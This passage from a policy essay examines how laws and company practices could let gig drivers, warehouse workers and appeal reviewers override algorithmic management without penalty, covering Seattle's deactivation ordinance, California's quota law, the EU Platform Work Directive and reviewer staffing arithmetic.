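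That principle would help an Amazon picker or a warehouse manager only if control included time to intervene and protection from punishment for doing so. Otherwise, an employer could name a person in control without changing that person's targets. Any new law is also years away. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws came five years later. On the same schedule, a proposal made now would reach workers at the end of 2031.

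### Removing the penalty

Seattle restricts penalties more directly. Its App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance, in force since January 2025, bars companies from deactivating workers for declining offers, however many. It also bars them from deactivating workers for cancelling with good cause or for having too low an average customer rating. Companies must normally give 14 days' notice, except in cases of egregious misconduct, and have a person review the decision. The ordinance covers delivery and other app work but not ride-hailing, which Washington State regulates separately.

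This reduces the added risk of deactivation from a refusal to zero in the earlier formula for drivers. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in about a dozen countries said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. But under the ordinance, a company can still offer its best work to people with high acceptance rates, so a courier who declines a dangerous job may keep the account but earn less.

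Uber and Instacart challenged the ordinance in court, and a federal judge refused to block it before it took effect. Seattle postponed full enforcement until June 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

Colorado's 2024 ride-hailing law relies more on disclosure and appeals. Companies must explain their deactivation policies and give drivers a chance to have decisions reconsidered. Disclosure helps drivers estimate how risky an override is, but it doesn't limit that risk. Amazon's published delivery policy in Colorado could still let it deactivate a driver over a single late parcel.

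A company could reduce the penalty for justified deviations by adding a reason code, a button that records why the worker departed from the plan. If a driver tapped "flooded road", the score would exclude any resulting lateness. Uber already exempts some safety cancellations, and Amazon's warehouse managers can deduct time lost to equipment faults. These exemptions suggest that the idea is practical, but they don't show how many more workers override the algorithm when an exemption is available.

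The code can make a detour worthwhile even if the company rejects some explanations. For the driver on the hazardous street, an unexcused detour had an expected penalty of $60, and the detour becomes worthwhile if the company accepts 42% of the explanations it would previously have ignored. For the driver who already has a strike, the company would have to accept about 81%. Reliable exemptions therefore matter most to the drivers with the worst records, whom a company may be least inclined to believe.

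Drivers who pad fares could tap the same button. Checking every claim would be expensive, but the company could check one in ten at random. If padding a fare earns $20 and a check always exposes a lie, a $200 penalty for lying would cancel the expected gain. If checks wrongly reject 5% of honest claims, the expected penalty for an honest driver is

0.1 × 0.05 × $200 = $1

This is far less than $60, because the company punishes false reasons instead of all detours. If checks expose only half the lies, the penalty has to double to $400, and the honest driver's expected penalty rises to $2. The figures are invented, and real checks may be less reliable. A driver without a camera could have trouble proving that a road was flooded, so the company should accept weather records and other drivers' reports.

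### Clear rules and credible appeals

Workers can make better use of an exemption if they know it exists. Article 9 of the directive requires platforms to tell workers the main factors their automated systems use, how much each one counts, and the grounds for closing an account. A Flex driver deciding whether to risk delivering a parcel late would no longer have to guess the consequences from Facebook groups.

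There is some evidence that strict control is compatible with good performance if the rules are clear. Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, surveyed 464 Indian gig workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and parcel delivery. They studied whether supportive practices, such as training, fair pay and useful feedback, improve performance by making workers feel that they and the platform are committed to each other.

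Arunkumar and colleagues estimated this effect at 0.088 among the quarter of workers under the least algorithmic control, 0.041 among the middle half, and 0.092 among the quarter under the most. The effect on workers' wellbeing was positive and about the same in all three groups. They call the middle range a "murky middle", where software restricts workers but leaves them unsure what they are supposed to do. They argue that clear rules and credible ways to correct mistakes can make strong control workable.

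That explanation is plausible, but the main results don't test it well. The questionnaire mostly measured how strict the control was, not how clear. The study surveyed workers without changing anyone's rules, so differences between platforms or workers could also explain the pattern. The result also depends on the statistical method, since a conventional linear model showed no significant effect on performance. The study offers some reason to explain rules and allow appeals, but it doesn't measure whether workers then make more or better overrides.

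### Counting safe work as productive time

Several American states limit warehouse quotas. California's law, AB 701, took effect in January 2022 and covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state's warehouses. Employers must describe each quota in writing, along with any penalty for missing it. They can't require workers to meet a quota that prevents them from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or following health and safety law, and they can't punish workers for missing such a quota.

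California also requires employers to count the time workers spend complying with health and safety law as productive time. This kind of time credit suits the small, repeated overrides in a warehouse better than a reason code would. The stower whose use of a step stool lowers her rate from 267 items an hour to 248 couldn't enter a reason for every high shelf. If the software credited her with the extra ten seconds each time, her recorded rate would stay at 267.

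The credit applies to safety steps required by law, so a worker might have to show that the law, and not just company advice, required her to use the stool. She can request her own work-speed data for the previous 90 days, which would help her show that the quota left too little time. If the employer punishes her within 90 days of that request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

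Washington State's more specific law, in force since July 2024, requires quotas to include time for rest breaks, walking to the toilet, and fetching tools or safety equipment. New York's quota law, in force since June 2023, protects breaks and toilet visits, and a later state law requires large warehouse employers to run programmes to reduce physical strain. Minnesota and Oregon also have quota laws.

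The largest publicised penalty came in 2024, when California fined Amazon $5.9 million over two warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands. The state counted 59,017 violations in less than five months and charged $100 for each. Amazon appealed and denied having fixed quotas, saying that it assessed workers partly by comparing them with their colleagues. California's labour commissioner replied that this kind of system was exactly what the law was meant to prevent.

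The citations were for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas. They don't show that the quotas were unsafe, or that anyone worked more slowly afterwards. Regulators can prove that a notice is missing more easily than they can prove that a quota leaves too little time for safe lifting, so they may enforce the notice rule much more often than the safety rule. A better measure of success would be whether more workers use stools and lift heavy items in pairs after an employer changes its quotas.

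Time credits could also help appeal reviewers. If confirming a decision takes 5 minutes and reversing it takes 25, a reversal should count as five confirmations. A reviewer who makes 25 confirmations and 11 reversals in 400 minutes would then score 80, the same as one who makes 80 confirmations in that time, so correcting errors would not lower a reviewer's score.

The weights have to be accurate, however. If a routine reversal takes ten minutes but earns credit for 25, reviewers gain 15 minutes by reversing a decision, whether or not it was wrong. The firm would then be encouraging too many reversals instead of too many confirmations. It could limit this by basing the credit on how long each type of case usually takes.

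### How many reviewers a platform needs

A platform can also estimate how many errors to expect and hire enough people to correct them. If confirming a decision takes 5 minutes and reversing one takes 25, as before, a reviewer can handle 43 cases per shift when 30% of the software's decisions are wrong. The table extends the calculation to other error rates at a platform with 600 cases a day, assuming that reviewers recognise every error.

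| Wrong decisions | Minutes per case | Cases per shift | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 80 | 8 |
| 10% | 7 | 68 | 9 |
| 20% | 9 | 53 | 12 |
| 30% | 11 | 43 | 14 |
| 40% | 13 | 36 | 17 |

These are minimums. With an hour of breaks in each shift, a platform with 30% errors would need 16 reviewers instead of 14. It should also have some spare capacity, because errors may arrive in groups, for example when a mapping fault affects an entire district on the same day.

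Suppose one platform employs eight reviewers and another employs 14. At each, 30% of the 600 decisions, or 180, are wrong, and for simplicity the reviewers take no breaks. The eight reviewers have time to reverse 42 of the errors, while the 14 have time to reverse them all. If a reviewer costs $230 a shift, the six extra reviewers cost $1,380 and correct 138 more errors. That is $10 per correction, far less than the $3,000 a driver's account is worth. Even if the extra reviewers caught only a tenth of those errors, each correction would cost $100.

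But the platform pays the $10 and the driver gets most of the benefit, so the platform may not spend it voluntarily. The directive's staffing rule could change this, but it doesn't set a number for "sufficient." Regulators could ask each platform to publish its caseload, average review times and the error rate it used to decide how many people to hire.

Removing case quotas without hiring more reviewers would create a backlog. If the platform's eight reviewers took 11 minutes over each case, they would finish about 349 of the 600 cases that arrived each day, and the backlog would grow by about 251 a day. After 14 working days, a new appeal would take two weeks to reach a reviewer, and the platform would start to miss the directive's deadline for replies. A deactivated driver would also spend those two weeks without work unless the platform kept the account open during the appeal.

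Article 11's two-week deadline protects drivers from long waits, but it may also lead managers to hurry reviewers. Article 11 therefore can't work without Article 10's staffing rule, because a platform that meets the deadline by demanding 80 cases a shift will leave many drivers' accounts closed by mistake, even though it replies quickly.

Without a quota, some reviewers may work slowly. A manager could look into unusually long reviews without setting a target for everyone, and judge reviewers mainly on whether their decisions were right.

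### Auditing the decisions that reviewers confirm

Judging this requires checking confirmations as well as reversals. A firm could give a random sample of each to a second reviewer who has no quota and doesn't know what the first reviewer decided.

At the platform with eight reviewers, 558 of the 600 cases end in confirmation, and 138 of those confirmations are wrong. An audit of 100 randomly chosen confirmations would probably find about 25 errors, though the number could easily range from 17 to 33 by chance. At 15 minutes a case, the audit would take 25 hours, or just over three shifts. The firm could use the results to reopen accounts and correct its estimate of how many reviewers it needs.

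Audits of real cases complement tests with planted errors. Real cases include the disputes that reviewers face, but nobody knows the right answer in advance. An auditor may miss the same error as the first reviewer, particularly if both see the software's conclusion before the evidence. Auditors should therefore study the evidence before they see the conclusion, and in some cases contact the driver.

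Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. A platform could include an audit like this in the evaluation, but a fault might then go uncorrected for up to two years, so it would be better to check a small sample every month.

Audits can add to the pressure on reviewers. If managers rank reviewers by how often auditors disagree with them, reviewers will try to predict the auditor's opinion and may avoid unusual cases where two careful people could differ. It would be safer to use audit results first to correct the software, instructions and caseload, and to discipline only reviewers who repeatedly ignore clear evidence.

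### When pressure moves to another metric

A firm that loses one metric can often replace it with another. Uber stopped deactivating drivers for low acceptance rates but still ties rewards to those rates in many American cities. A warehouse that drops its hourly quota can rank workers against each other, and a platform that drops its case quota can track reviewers' average time per case. A reviewer pressed to average six minutes a case has no more time for reversals than one who must close 80 cases in a shift.

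Lawmakers can ban particular metrics or a harmful effect. Seattle's rule on declined offers takes the first approach. It is fairly easy to check whether a company deactivated someone for a low acceptance rate, but the rule doesn't cover new metrics the company adopts. The directive's ban on undue pressure applies to any automated system, including future ones, but a rider has to persuade a regulator or a court that the pressure was undue.

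A law would work better if it both banned undue pressure in general and listed some practices that always count, such as deadlines that require speeding or bonuses that reviewers lose by correcting errors. Regulators could add to the list as companies change their systems.

Workers can help identify the conditions that targets should allow for. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers about new technology improved the quality of their jobs and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to establish how often this would happen. Still, couriers know which gates are locked at 5 a.m., and reviewers know which cases take 25 minutes, so a company that asked them before setting its targets would probably need fewer exemptions afterwards.
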